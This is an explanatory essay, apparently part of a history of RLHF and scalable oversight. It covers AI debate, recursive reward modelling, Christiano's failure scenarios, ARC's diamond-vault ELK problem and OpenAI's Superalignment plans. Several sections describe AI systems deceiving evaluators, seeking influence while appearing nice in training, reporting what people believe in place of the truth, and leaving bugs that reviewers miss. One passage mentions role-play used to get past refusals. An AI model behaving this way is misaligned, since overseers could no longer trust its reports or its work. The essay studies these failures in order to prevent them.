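RLHF belongs in the second row. A system can find solutions that the judge could never have found, but the judge has to be able to check them. For example, the judge may need to know whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. If there is one, the system can show it to the judge. If there isn't, the system may have nothing so simple to show. Adding an opponent solves this problem, because the opponent can win by producing a round trip if one exists. If a strong enough opponent can't produce one, the judge can conclude that there is none.

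With more turns, the judge can settle questions that would otherwise take an impossible amount of checking. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks how many are below 500,000. If she truthfully answers 41,538, she must be claiming 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many. Bob then points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide it again. Her numbers must add up, so whenever her total for a range is wrong, her number for at least one half is wrong too. After about twenty rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

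PSPACE, the class in the last row, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect debaters would produce the right answer. They called this an analogy. Researchers can't choose how a human judge behaves, as they can with a program, and real AI systems don't debate perfectly.

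The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, an honest debater might know the right answer but lack the time to defend it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the correct answer can expect to do better even when its computing time is limited. This is a stronger result for AI systems, but it still doesn't establish what a human judge would do.

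#### Arguing over handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tried a very simple form of debate with pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each picture, while the debaters saw the whole picture. One debater always argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, and could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them.

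| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's wins when the liar can change story | Honest debater's wins when the liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels and a liar committed to one digit, debate cut the judge's error rate from 40.6% to 11.1%. The researchers scored the liar on its best result across all nine wrong digits, so the improvement doesn't come simply from narrowing the judge's choice from ten digits to two. The commitment was crucial because without it, the liar won whenever the judge guessed wrong, even if the lie changed during the game.

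The liar was especially good at passing off a 5 as an 8 and a 4 as a 9. The researchers thought this was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, an honest debater would want to show the judge the empty space where the 8 would have another stroke, but the rules didn't allow it. A debate can therefore fail when the honest side knows the truth but cannot show the decisive evidence.

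The experiment tested debaters who knew more than the judge. The researchers used this as a substitute for debaters who think better than the judge, because AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people. The debaters searched through possible moves with full access to the judge, rather than learning to debate, and the debates used no language. The researchers also informally played a similar game with human debaters and a human judge, about whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could talk freely but reveal only one pixel, and the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie. They left formal experiments with people for later.

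#### Whether people would make good judges

The debate paper has a long section on reasons to worry, many of them about the judge. People tend to evaluate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. If Alice begins with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Bob also needs to be about as capable as Alice, or she may tell lies that he can't refute. This is why the proposal has the systems play against copies of themselves.

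The judge may also not understand the subject of the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they argue until their disagreement narrows to a single logical step. The judge may be able to check that step without knowing what most of the words in it mean. The researchers expected the example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people can check steps this way or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

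They also admitted that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They answered that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool whoever rewards it, and that a debate at least includes an opponent who gains by exposing the trick. But this assumes that judges will recognise the trick once it is pointed out. Leike and colleagues listed this among the questions that needed more evidence. They asked whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are much better than the judges at persuasion and deception, and whether it is still harder to lie when the facts are not easy to check.

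### Recursive reward modelling

The DeepMind proposal stays closest to RLHF because people still rate the results, though with help from systems trained earlier. Researchers first use ordinary human feedback to train an assistant for a job that people can judge. The assistant then helps people evaluate a second system as it learns a harder job, the second helps them evaluate a third, and so on.

Leike and colleagues give the example of training an AI to write a fantasy novel. The evaluator would have to read a whole novel to give a single rating, which is slow and expensive. AI assistants could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar, describing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. These tasks are simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

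Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams. Such a company can do work that no member could do or even evaluate alone. But employees sometimes neglect whatever their managers don't evaluate, and an AI system might do the same. If nobody assesses whether the novel's ending makes sense, for instance, the training gives the system no reason to write one that does. Leike and colleagues warn that a system might push any aspect the evaluation omits in an arbitrary direction. They hope to train one assistant to propose what the evaluation should cover and another to point out what is missing.

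They also leave open whether small mistakes by one assistant lead to larger mistakes in the next. The argument for safety works like a mathematical induction. The first assistant is trustworthy because people can judge its work directly, and each trustworthy assistant makes it possible to train the next. This works only if researchers can keep the errors from growing. Otherwise the induction fails at some level, and people may not be able to tell which one.

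Leike and colleagues presented their proposal as a set of research questions that would show whether reward modelling can scale, not as a plan guaranteed to achieve alignment. They were still optimistic, because they saw the difficulties as concrete technical problems.

### Is it easier to evaluate work than to do it?

Recursive reward modelling depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues use "easier" to mean that it takes less labour or effort, or fewer insights.

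Their examples include scientific research. Writing an excellent paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, but peer reviewers routinely assess papers with much less effort. They also point out that most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, which would mean that for some problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one.

The point about P and NP supports the assumption less than it seems to, though. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even if P and NP are different, this doesn't show that running a company or designing a drug belongs to that class. Peer review is closer to real work, but a reviewer who finds a paper convincing hasn't repeated the experiments.

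The assumption fails for bare yes-or-no answers. An engineer who is told only that a bridge design is safe may have to do the whole analysis to check. Leike and colleagues propose also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

Six months earlier, Irving and colleagues had noted that an answer with an explanation may still have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect, a problem this reply doesn't fully solve. Researchers could train another system to point out flaws, but people may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, and a criticism of that criticism might be wrong too. With debate, Irving and colleagues try to follow this sequence of criticisms to its end, assuming it eventually reaches something a person can judge.

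Go illustrates both the problem and the solution. Only someone who plays about as well as AlphaZero can tell how good one of its moves is. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with the best countermove it can find, and the two can continue until the game is over. Even a novice can then see which side has the higher score.

Unlike a game of Go, an argument about economic policy has no rules or final score that everyone accepts, and two systems could go on making points that people can't judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that few problems are naturally games in which one player wins and the other loses. Whether people can judge a given task therefore depends partly on whether someone can find a form of help that reduces it to something they can check.

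### What would happen if nobody solved the problem

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano also describes a world in which people keep optimising AI systems for things that are easy to measure. He contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. An AI can get better at persuasion by trying many strategies and seeing which ones work. It can't learn this way whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly.

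Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expected machine learning to make this much worse by searching through far more strategies. A police force might at first reduce complaints and make people feel safer by preventing crime, but eventually do so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Companies might make money by manipulating customers, and advisers might convince investors that their money is doing good when it isn't.

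For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures, as the OpenAI researchers did when they noticed the fake grasp and added white lines. But as the world became more complex, people would need AI to find the problems and choose the measures, and they would have to train that AI on something measurable too. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because many really would be getting richer and experts would legitimately disagree about whether the overall situation was good.

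In the comments, he discussed something very similar to RLHF, though his subject was broader. He thought people could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone by training them to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. But when things had gone badly wrong, he wrote, the videos would still look fine, and the real problem would lie in complicated facts that people couldn't understand. The robot hand failed in a similar way, but here the failure would affect an entire society.

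The second part of the essay describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce a system that wants influence for its own sake. Such a system would have reason to perform well in training, because people give more influence to systems that seem helpful. Giving high ratings to systems that seem nice would then reward the ones best at seeming nice. If many automated systems depended on each other, a war or a cyberattack might start a chain of failures from which people couldn't recover.

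Christiano presented these as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want. In reply to a reader, he wrote that in his median outcome, people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay is therefore much stronger evidence of how he expected failure to happen than of how likely he thought it was.

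Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, doubted that the gradual failure could last long. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, and that if they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control almost completely. Christiano agreed that the gradual stage might be brief, but he had concentrated on it because he thought it was people's last chance to prevent the outcome. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the gradual failure is likely enough to be worth worrying about, although its author didn't consider any of the objections decisive.

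Shulman's argument depends on people being able to recognise which AI systems are better aligned, and Christiano has continued to worry that they may not be able to. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that in the most likely dangerous scenarios, very few people understand the most important domains.

### Models that were too small

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all needed AI systems that could give useful help with difficult questions. In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate with pixels instead of language because language models were still far from human performance. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on puzzles that a program could break into smaller parts.

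Christiano had expected this to change sooner. In a 2023 discussion, he wrote that he had thought debate and decomposition would start to work in interesting ways with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. He said he "was off by about 2 orders of magnitude", meaning the methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger.

He considered this the most compelling argument that his early work on RLHF had made little difference. If the follow-up methods only began to work after GPT-3, he could have left RLHF to others, who would eventually have developed it anyway, and spent those years on research better suited to small models. RLHF worked with much smaller models, so OpenAI could apply it to language models by 2019, while the methods meant to make up for its limits still needed AI that could help.

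## 2019 to 2022: what the language-model papers claimed and did not claim

When OpenAI first applied RLHF to language models in 2019, it chose tasks that any careful reader could judge. Over the next three years, its researchers and their former colleagues at Anthropic went from short pieces of text to general-purpose assistants. They reported large improvements, but in their papers' discussion sections they were mostly cautious when they wrote about work that people can't judge.

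### Short texts

Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Evaluators picked the best of four continuations. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

Evaluators preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though the model mostly copied whole sentences. They slightly preferred a program that copied the first three sentences of each post. The researchers concluded that they and their evaluators had different ideas of what made a good summary. They called it "perilous" to test a model with the same group of people whose choices had trained it, because the test might show only that the model had learned to please them.

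The paper's abstract calls reward learning for language "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". The conclusion is more modest, describing the work as "a step in the direction of scalable reward learning for language". Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all require people and AI systems to discuss complicated subjects, and the researchers thought language models were unlikely to be ready for the full versions of those methods.

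Stiennon and colleagues went back to Reddit posts a year later and supervised their evaluators much more closely, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their work throughout the project. The evaluators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The human summaries were fairly easy to beat, since the people who wrote the posts had also written the summaries.

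The researchers also tested the effect of training a policy too hard against a fixed reward model. A little training improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less even as the reward model's scores kept rising, and eventually the model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people thought were worse. People were right about which summaries were worse, so new comparisons could have corrected the reward model, as they did with the endless rallies in Pong.

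Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their techniques could apply to "any task where it is feasible for humans to evaluate". They were "particularly interested" in tasks that people can't easily evaluate, where they said it is especially hard to tell whether a system is doing what its designers want. They suggested training AI to help with the evaluation. They still called their techniques "promising steps towards mitigating the risks" from more capable systems, which was a hope rather than an experimental result.

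### Summarising books that evaluators had not read

In 2021, many of the same people tried the harder task of training GPT-3 to summarise whole novels (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). Their evaluators took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary, which made ordinary RLHF impractical.

The researchers avoided this by splitting up the task.

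1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words each.
2. The model summarises each passage.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
4. The model summarises the new summaries in the same way, usually for two more rounds, until there is one summary of the whole book.

Evaluators compared pairs of summaries at every level, but they only had to read the text the model had been summarising, which might be a passage from the novel or a page of earlier summaries. For a passage, reading took about two and a half minutes and comparing two summaries took a minute and a half. The researchers estimated that the human time needed for 100,000 of these small tasks would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

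"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" (2021) was the first serious attempt by RLHF's developers to combine human feedback with the proposals of 2018. Wu and colleagues describe their method as a version of iterated amplification in which a program, rather than a person, decides how to divide the task. It is also a form of recursive reward modelling, because the summaries of earlier parts help people evaluate the summary of the whole. Unlike the 2018 puzzle experiments, it used human judgments of natural-language text.

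#### How good the summaries were

To test the model, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently for GPT-3 to have seen them in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, scores that human-written summaries also sometimes received. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events and left out important things. The model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with his election as president, while the best human summary covers his childhood, marriage and early career first.

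Some mistakes came from the way the method divided the books. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model received only that passage and wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage". An evaluator at the next level, reading a page of summaries, could not tell that this was wrong. The researchers had told evaluators to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, so an accurate summary of a false statement counted as accurate.

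Wu and colleagues would have liked evaluators to be able to look things up in the book, but their models could take in only short texts, and looking things up would have made the evaluators' job harder. Mistakes therefore built up from level to level, and the finished summaries received lower ratings than any of the individual steps. Training on the higher levels didn't help much, since a model trained on only the opening section of each book and the first round of combining summaries did about as well as one trained on every level.

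Even a better model might miss things when it summarises a book chapter by chapter. A novelist can show two characters falling in love through dozens of small details, none important enough to include in a chapter summary. A summary of the whole book, written from the chapter summaries, would then leave out the love story. The researchers said that dividing tasks up might be "fundamentally limiting", and left open which tasks it suits.

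They nevertheless concluded that the method can be "a practical approach to scalable oversight" for difficult tasks involving long documents. This is a reasonable reading of the results if "practical" means that people can afford to train a model this way. The experiment is weaker evidence about superhuman systems. People can summarise a novel, though slowly, and the researchers found out how bad the average summary was by paying people to read the books. If nobody could do or check the task, the researchers would have had only the evaluators' ratings of the individual steps, which were higher.

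### InstructGPT

In the next OpenAI paper, Ouyang and colleagues returned to ordinary RLHF and trained GPT-3 to follow the kinds of instructions OpenAI's customers sent. Almost half of these asked for a piece of writing, and others asked for ideas, answers or summaries. About 40 contractors wrote examples and ranked the model's outputs.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest one, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The main RLHF run used less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

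Companies adopted the method quickly because of these numbers. But according to a footnote, the researchers generally told contractors to skip comparisons that required expertise they didn't have. This avoided training on guesses but also removed many of the cases where the originators expected RLHF to struggle, so the 85% mostly reflects answers that the contractors felt able to judge.

Even there, InstructGPT picked up some of its evaluators' habits. Asked what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately because too many factors were involved, although in this case anyone can see that the pumpkin will probably explode. The researchers suspected that the model hedged so much partly because they had told contractors to reward modesty about uncertain things.

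Ouyang and colleagues wrote that improving existing models let them learn from experience what worked, but had the disadvantage that they were "not directly facing alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems". They called RLHF "an important building block" in several proposals for aligning such systems, citing amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. They also noted that RLHF had been used to summarise books, a task with some of the same difficulties. They described their models as neither fully aligned nor fully safe, their work as a first step, and alignment techniques as "not a panacea".

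Other passages sound more confident. The researchers say they have "validated alignment techniques from research in the real world", and that their results are "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". An alignment tax is what developers lose, in money or performance, by making a model behave as intended. If the tax is high, they may decide not to use the technique. The results support the claim that RLHF was useful and had a low tax for the models of 2022. But someone who read only these sentences could easily take "validated" to mean that the method would keep working on much more capable models.

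InstructGPT often followed instructions about computer code or in languages other than English, although its training included very few of either. If models can extend what they learn to tasks that nobody supervised, people may not have to judge everything the models do. Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on whether models would keep generalizing this way as they became more capable.

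### Anthropic's baseline

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic's first alignment paper, explains why its researchers wanted to work on existing language models. Some researchers expected extremely capable AI to present a completely different kind of alignment problem. Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote, "We share this concern", but they thought the best way to study it was to "first establish an aligned baseline at current capability levels".

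"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) set out a project that would teach the researchers something whether or not it succeeded. If they could make current models helpful, honest and harmless, they would study how the techniques held up in more capable models and try to find ways to break them. If they kept failing, they would know which problems were hardest and have a persuasive argument for more caution. The paper compares simple techniques, such as giving the model a long prompt with examples of good behaviour, and studies how well models learn to predict preferences. It doesn't yet train an assistant with RLHF.

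A year before ChatGPT was released, Askell and colleagues also worried that progress "might be used as an excuse for carelessness" or lead people to conclude that the alignment problem was already solved.

Bai and colleagues then trained the assistant with RLHF. They called their earlier paper "step zero" and this one "step one". Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but the researchers advised caution because the test wasn't very representative or demanding.

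The comparison with writers also led to one of the clearest statements of RLHF's limits in these papers. In one example, someone asks about the word "gaol". The writer traces it to medieval Latin *gabiola*, while the assistant gives *gaolium* and adds that people still occasionally use "gaol" to mean a low-security prison. Both answers are fluent and sound well informed, and most evaluators would have to look up the details to tell which was better. Bai and colleagues concluded that "once model errors become sufficiently subtle, they will no longer be penalized appropriately", and that the model's incentives may then no longer be aligned.

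That sentence doesn't estimate when errors will become too subtle, but the researchers thought this was already starting to happen. They wrote that they were encountering examples that pointed to the limits of human feedback, "and so we need to begin to develop other methods". For honesty, they hoped to use techniques that don't rely on human judgment, since people can check many facts in other ways. They also worried that their training might align models only "on the surface", with harmful tendencies that would appear in less obvious situations.

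The same paper has some of the most optimistic passages of the period. In an early heading, the researchers claim that alignment with human values has "many benefits and essentially no cost to performance". Their evidence was that RLHF improved the larger models' scores on most standard tests, although small models got worse. They add in the discussion that behaving in an aligned way "is just another capability", so larger models might learn it more easily. This is hard to reconcile with the warning about subtle errors, because a more capable model may be better at learning what evaluators want but is also likely to make mistakes that are harder for them to find. The researchers limited their optimism about helpfulness and harmlessness to "present capability levels".

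### The diamond in the vault

Christiano had also left OpenAI by then to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In December 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described an extreme case of evaluators who can't tell what has happened. In this case, however, the AI system already has the information the evaluators lack.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a vault and protects a diamond inside it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch the predicted video and rate how good the outcome looks. Another model learns to predict these ratings, and the system searches for plans that will score highly. In RLHF, researchers use predicted ratings to train a policy ahead of time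 instead of searching for each plan.

The danger is that some plans would change what the camera shows without protecting the diamond. Suppose a thief takes the diamond, but the camera has been hacked to show it still in place. People would rate this video the same as one of a real diamond. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor may have had to represent the tampering, and in that sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone.

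The obvious solution is to train a third model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" using the predictor's internal workings. Researchers could train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer. The reporter might become what ARC calls a direct translator, which translates the predictor's knowledge into an honest answer, as the researchers intended. Or it might become what ARC calls a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

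| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Empty vault | "It's gone" | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Diamond stolen, camera hacked | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" | "It's there" |

In the first two situations, both reporters give the right answer, so researchers can't tell from human labels which one they have trained. The reporters differ only in the third, where the person is wrong. If situations like this get into the training data, training will favour the human simulator, which repeats what people believe. Suppose people label 10,000 situations and a hacked camera fools them in 50. The human simulator will match all 10,000 labels, and the direct translator will appear to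 make 50 mistakes.

Researchers could hack the camera themselves and label those situations correctly. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who knows about that trick. Such a reporter would still give the wrong answer when the system found a trick the researchers hadn't thought of.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions to its ELK problem in early 2022. *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. The camera shows the same thing whether the diamond is safe or a hacked camera is hiding the theft, so a human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator can give different answers. The difficulty is that a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to some irrelevant difference between the two situations.

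Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that would work even in bad cases. Their argument doesn't prove that a real system would become a human simulator, and they didn't claim that this was likely. *Prizes for ELK proposals* also presents it as a possibility. The predictor and a person each have their own model of the same world, and there should be some way to translate between the two. But nobody knew how to train a reporter to find that translation, and a simple search for anything that matched people's answers might find the human simulator instead.

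Ouyang and colleagues also recommended this research to readers who wondered how far InstructGPT's ability to follow kinds of instructions it hadn't been trained on would extend. InstructGPT had learned something more general than its training examples, but that alone isn't reassuring. In the vault example, "say what is true" and "say what people would believe" are both general rules that fit the same examples.

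### A plan that began with RLHF

In August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, a plan by Leike, Schulman and Jeff Wu for what would come after RLHF. Researchers would first train AI systems with human feedback, then train systems to help people evaluate, and finally train systems to do alignment research.

In the post, Leike, Schulman and Wu considered RLHF a core component of the methods that might align artificial general intelligence, but they did not expect it to be sufficient, because more capable models would do work that is much harder for people to evaluate, such as finding every flaw in a large program. The post goes further than the InstructGPT paper, which all three had also co-written and which describes RLHF as a building block for future methods.

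They were more hopeful about the plan as a whole. Its goal was to build "a sufficiently aligned AI system that can help us solve all other ...", and they thought they could probably build one that would substantially advance alignment research even without fundamentally new ideas. They believed evaluating this research is much easier than producing it, especially with help from AI. They expected human researchers to gradually spend less time on their own ideas and more time reviewing the AI's.

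This is the assumption behind recursive reward modelling, applied to AI safety research. If it is right, people can hand most of the work to AI and still catch bad ideas. Otherwise, they might approve a safety method that looks convincing but doesn't work, then use it to train the next system.

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* came out on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT. The essay defends the entire three-part plan, so its optimism doesn't show that RLHF's success had changed his mind about its limits. He gives five reasons for optimism. AI had developed in ways that made alignment look easier than it once had. The goal was modest, because OpenAI only needed to align a system "capable enough to make more alignment progress than we can", rather than solve every alignment problem. Evaluation is generally easier than generation. Researchers could measure progress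 and improve their methods step by step. He was also confident that language models would become good enough to do useful alignment research.

Leike later said that InstructGPT had worked much better than he had hoped, and that when he began the 2017 project he had thought the team would more likely than not fail to make the method work well in the time they had. He accepted that such techniques might not align superintelligence, but RLHF's early success still influenced his view. He argued that failing to align even the systems of the day should have made everyone more pessimistic, so succeeding was a reason to become somewhat less so.

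Critics of the plan objected that an AI system good enough to help with alignment research would also be good at making AI more powerful, and might do that first. Leike had raised this risk in March 2022. Much of the daily work in alignment is similar to that in other machine learning research, so by the time AI could contribute significantly to alignment, it might already be automating the rest. OpenAI kept the basic plan anyway, and its Superalignment team took it up the following year.

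### The claims side by side

The table below includes the most optimistic passages as well as the most doubtful ones. In several cases both come from the same paper.

| Document | Claim about RLHF or the methods built on it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Reward learning for language is "a key to making RL practical and safe" | Broad promise, stated as a belief |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | "a step in the direction of scalable reward learning for language" | Modest promise |
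| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Applies to "any task where it is feasible for humans to evaluate" | Condition |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | "promising steps towards mitigating the risks from such capable systems" | Hedged promise about future systems |
| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | With tasks split into parts, "can be a practical approach to scalable oversight" | Promise, limited to tasks with long documents |
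| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Researchers should "first establish an aligned baseline at current capability levels" | Statement of purpose, covering alignment techniques in general |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2021 | Some futures "look great on camera but are actually catastrophically bad" | Possible failure of any method that relies on how outcomes look, with no estimate of its likelihood |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | "an important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems" | Promise about a component |
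| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique" | Strong promise about cost |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Subtle enough errors "will no longer be penalized appropriately" | Flat forecast, with no date |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Alignment has "essentially no cost to performance" | Strong promise, for the larger models tested |
| OpenAI, August 2022 | RLHF is a core component, but probably not sufficient to align artificial general intelligence | Direct statement of doubt |
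| Leike, December 2022 | The plan is "perfecting RLHF, AI-assisted human evaluation, and automated alignment research" | Optimism about all three parts together |

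## 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's Superalignment team starts from the premise that RLHF will not scale

In July 2023, seven months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its cofounders. Their plan, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, which according to Leike included everything on order.

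Leike and Sutskever wrote that methods such as RLHF depend on people's ability to supervise AI. Because people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", they wrote, these methods "will not scale to superintelligence". A year earlier, OpenAI had written only that RLHF would probably not be sufficient. The new forecast was unqualified, but it was about superintelligence, a term Leike and Sutskever said they chose over artificial general intelligence to stress a much higher level of ability.

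The forecast also assumes that good behaviour learned on tasks people can judge won't carry over to tasks they can't. If it did, poor supervision of the hard tasks would matter less. In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever warned that models might also stop generalising as favourably as they had so far.

The team was less categorical on its web page about research directions, where OpenAI wrote that current RLHF techniques "might not scale". OpenAI gave the hypothetical example of an AI system that proposes a million lines of extremely complicated code in a programming language it has devised itself. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code followed their instructions or was safe to run. If the code were in a familiar language, a company could hire more reviewers and split it up among them, but nobody would be an expert in a language the AI had just invented.

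Leike did not expect people to align a superintelligence directly. He said nobody knew how, and that the problem might be too hard for anyone alive today. The team therefore kept OpenAI's 2022 plan to hand alignment research to AI. The first system would be about as good at this research as a person. It would work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same for the next.

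### Why Leike expected RLHF to stop working

That summer, Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale". He thought people could still mostly tell which of two ChatGPT responses was better, since its tasks in 2023 weren't very complex. But AI systems would take on harder tasks, and "humans don't scale with AI progress". In another podcast interview that summer, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he said that many people shared his belief that RLHF wouldn't scale.

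In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike drew the argument as a graph, with task difficulty on one axis and AI progress on the other. As AI improves, it can do harder tasks, but people's ability to evaluate those tasks reliably doesn't improve with it. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where AI can do tasks that people can't reliably evaluate, but to remain useful for tasks they could. Neither axis showed time, so the graph didn't indicate when RLHF would start to fail.

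Leike thought that even before that point, RLHF taught models to repeat their evaluators' false beliefs and gave them less incentive to mention facts that the evaluators didn't know and couldn't reliably reward, for example in biology. He said it was "kind of crazy that RLHF works as well as it does".

As in his 2018 proposal at DeepMind, he wanted to give human evaluators AI assistants, such as a model that points out possible bugs. He told AXRP that this was a natural continuation of RLHF. His forecast that RLHF would not scale, like the earlier one, was therefore about evaluators working without AI help.

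### Mistakes that people find and mistakes that the system knows about

Suppose people give code a low rating whenever they find a bug in it. Leike wanted a model trained on these ratings to learn "I shouldn't make mistakes, or mistakes that I know are mistakes". But it might learn to avoid only the mistakes that people would find. Such a model could leave a security hole in a program because its training had taught it the kinds of bugs that reviewers miss.

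The words "that I know are mistakes" make the goal more realistic, because no system can avoid an error it has no way of recognising. People can still reasonably want it to use whatever knowledge it has. Getting it to do so is the same difficulty that the reporter posed in ARC's vault example.

Suppose a model could save work on 1,000 programs by leaving a bug in each, and reviewers would find 900 of the bugs. A model that avoids all bugs and a model that avoids only detectable ones would both write those 900 programs correctly and receive the same ratings for them. The second model would leave the bugs in the other 100. If reviewers rated these faulty programs as highly as correct ones, the ratings would not favour either model, and the outcome would depend on which of the two rules a neural network learns more easily. If the faulty programs looked slightly better, perhaps because they were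 shorter, the ratings would favour the model that leaves bugs.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for 80,000 Hours, raised a similar case in which people catch a model lying nine times out of ten and mistakenly reward the tenth lie. Some people expect this model to develop a general aversion to lying, as most humans do. Others expect it to become a sophisticated liar that tells the truth only when someone might catch a lie. Leike replied that nobody knew and that researchers should find out by experiment.

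Evidence from the models of the time was mixed. InstructGPT's training had carried over to languages other than English. ChatGPT had learned to refuse to help with crimes, but it often helped if users asked it to play a role. Leike said he couldn't explain the difference.

RLHF is therefore not certain to fail, because what people teach a system on easier tasks may carry over to tasks they can't judge. Leike had originally wanted to avoid depending on this by having people check a random sample of everything a system did, so that the unchecked work would be of the same kind as the checked work. This works only if people, with whatever help they have, can judge every kind of task in the sample. By 2023 he was asking whether researchers could learn to predict and improve how training carries over to tasks that people can't judge. Sutskever had been raising the question too, and Collin Burns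 led a new group at OpenAI to study it.

### Weak models in place of people

Burns, Leike, Sutskever and nine colleagues published the group's first results in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They couldn't yet test how people would supervise a broadly superhuman model, so they had small models supervise large ones.

1. Researchers train a small model on the correct answers to a task. This model is the weak supervisor, and it still makes many mistakes.
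2. The weak supervisor labels a new set of examples.
3. Researchers train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. Its score is the strong ceiling.

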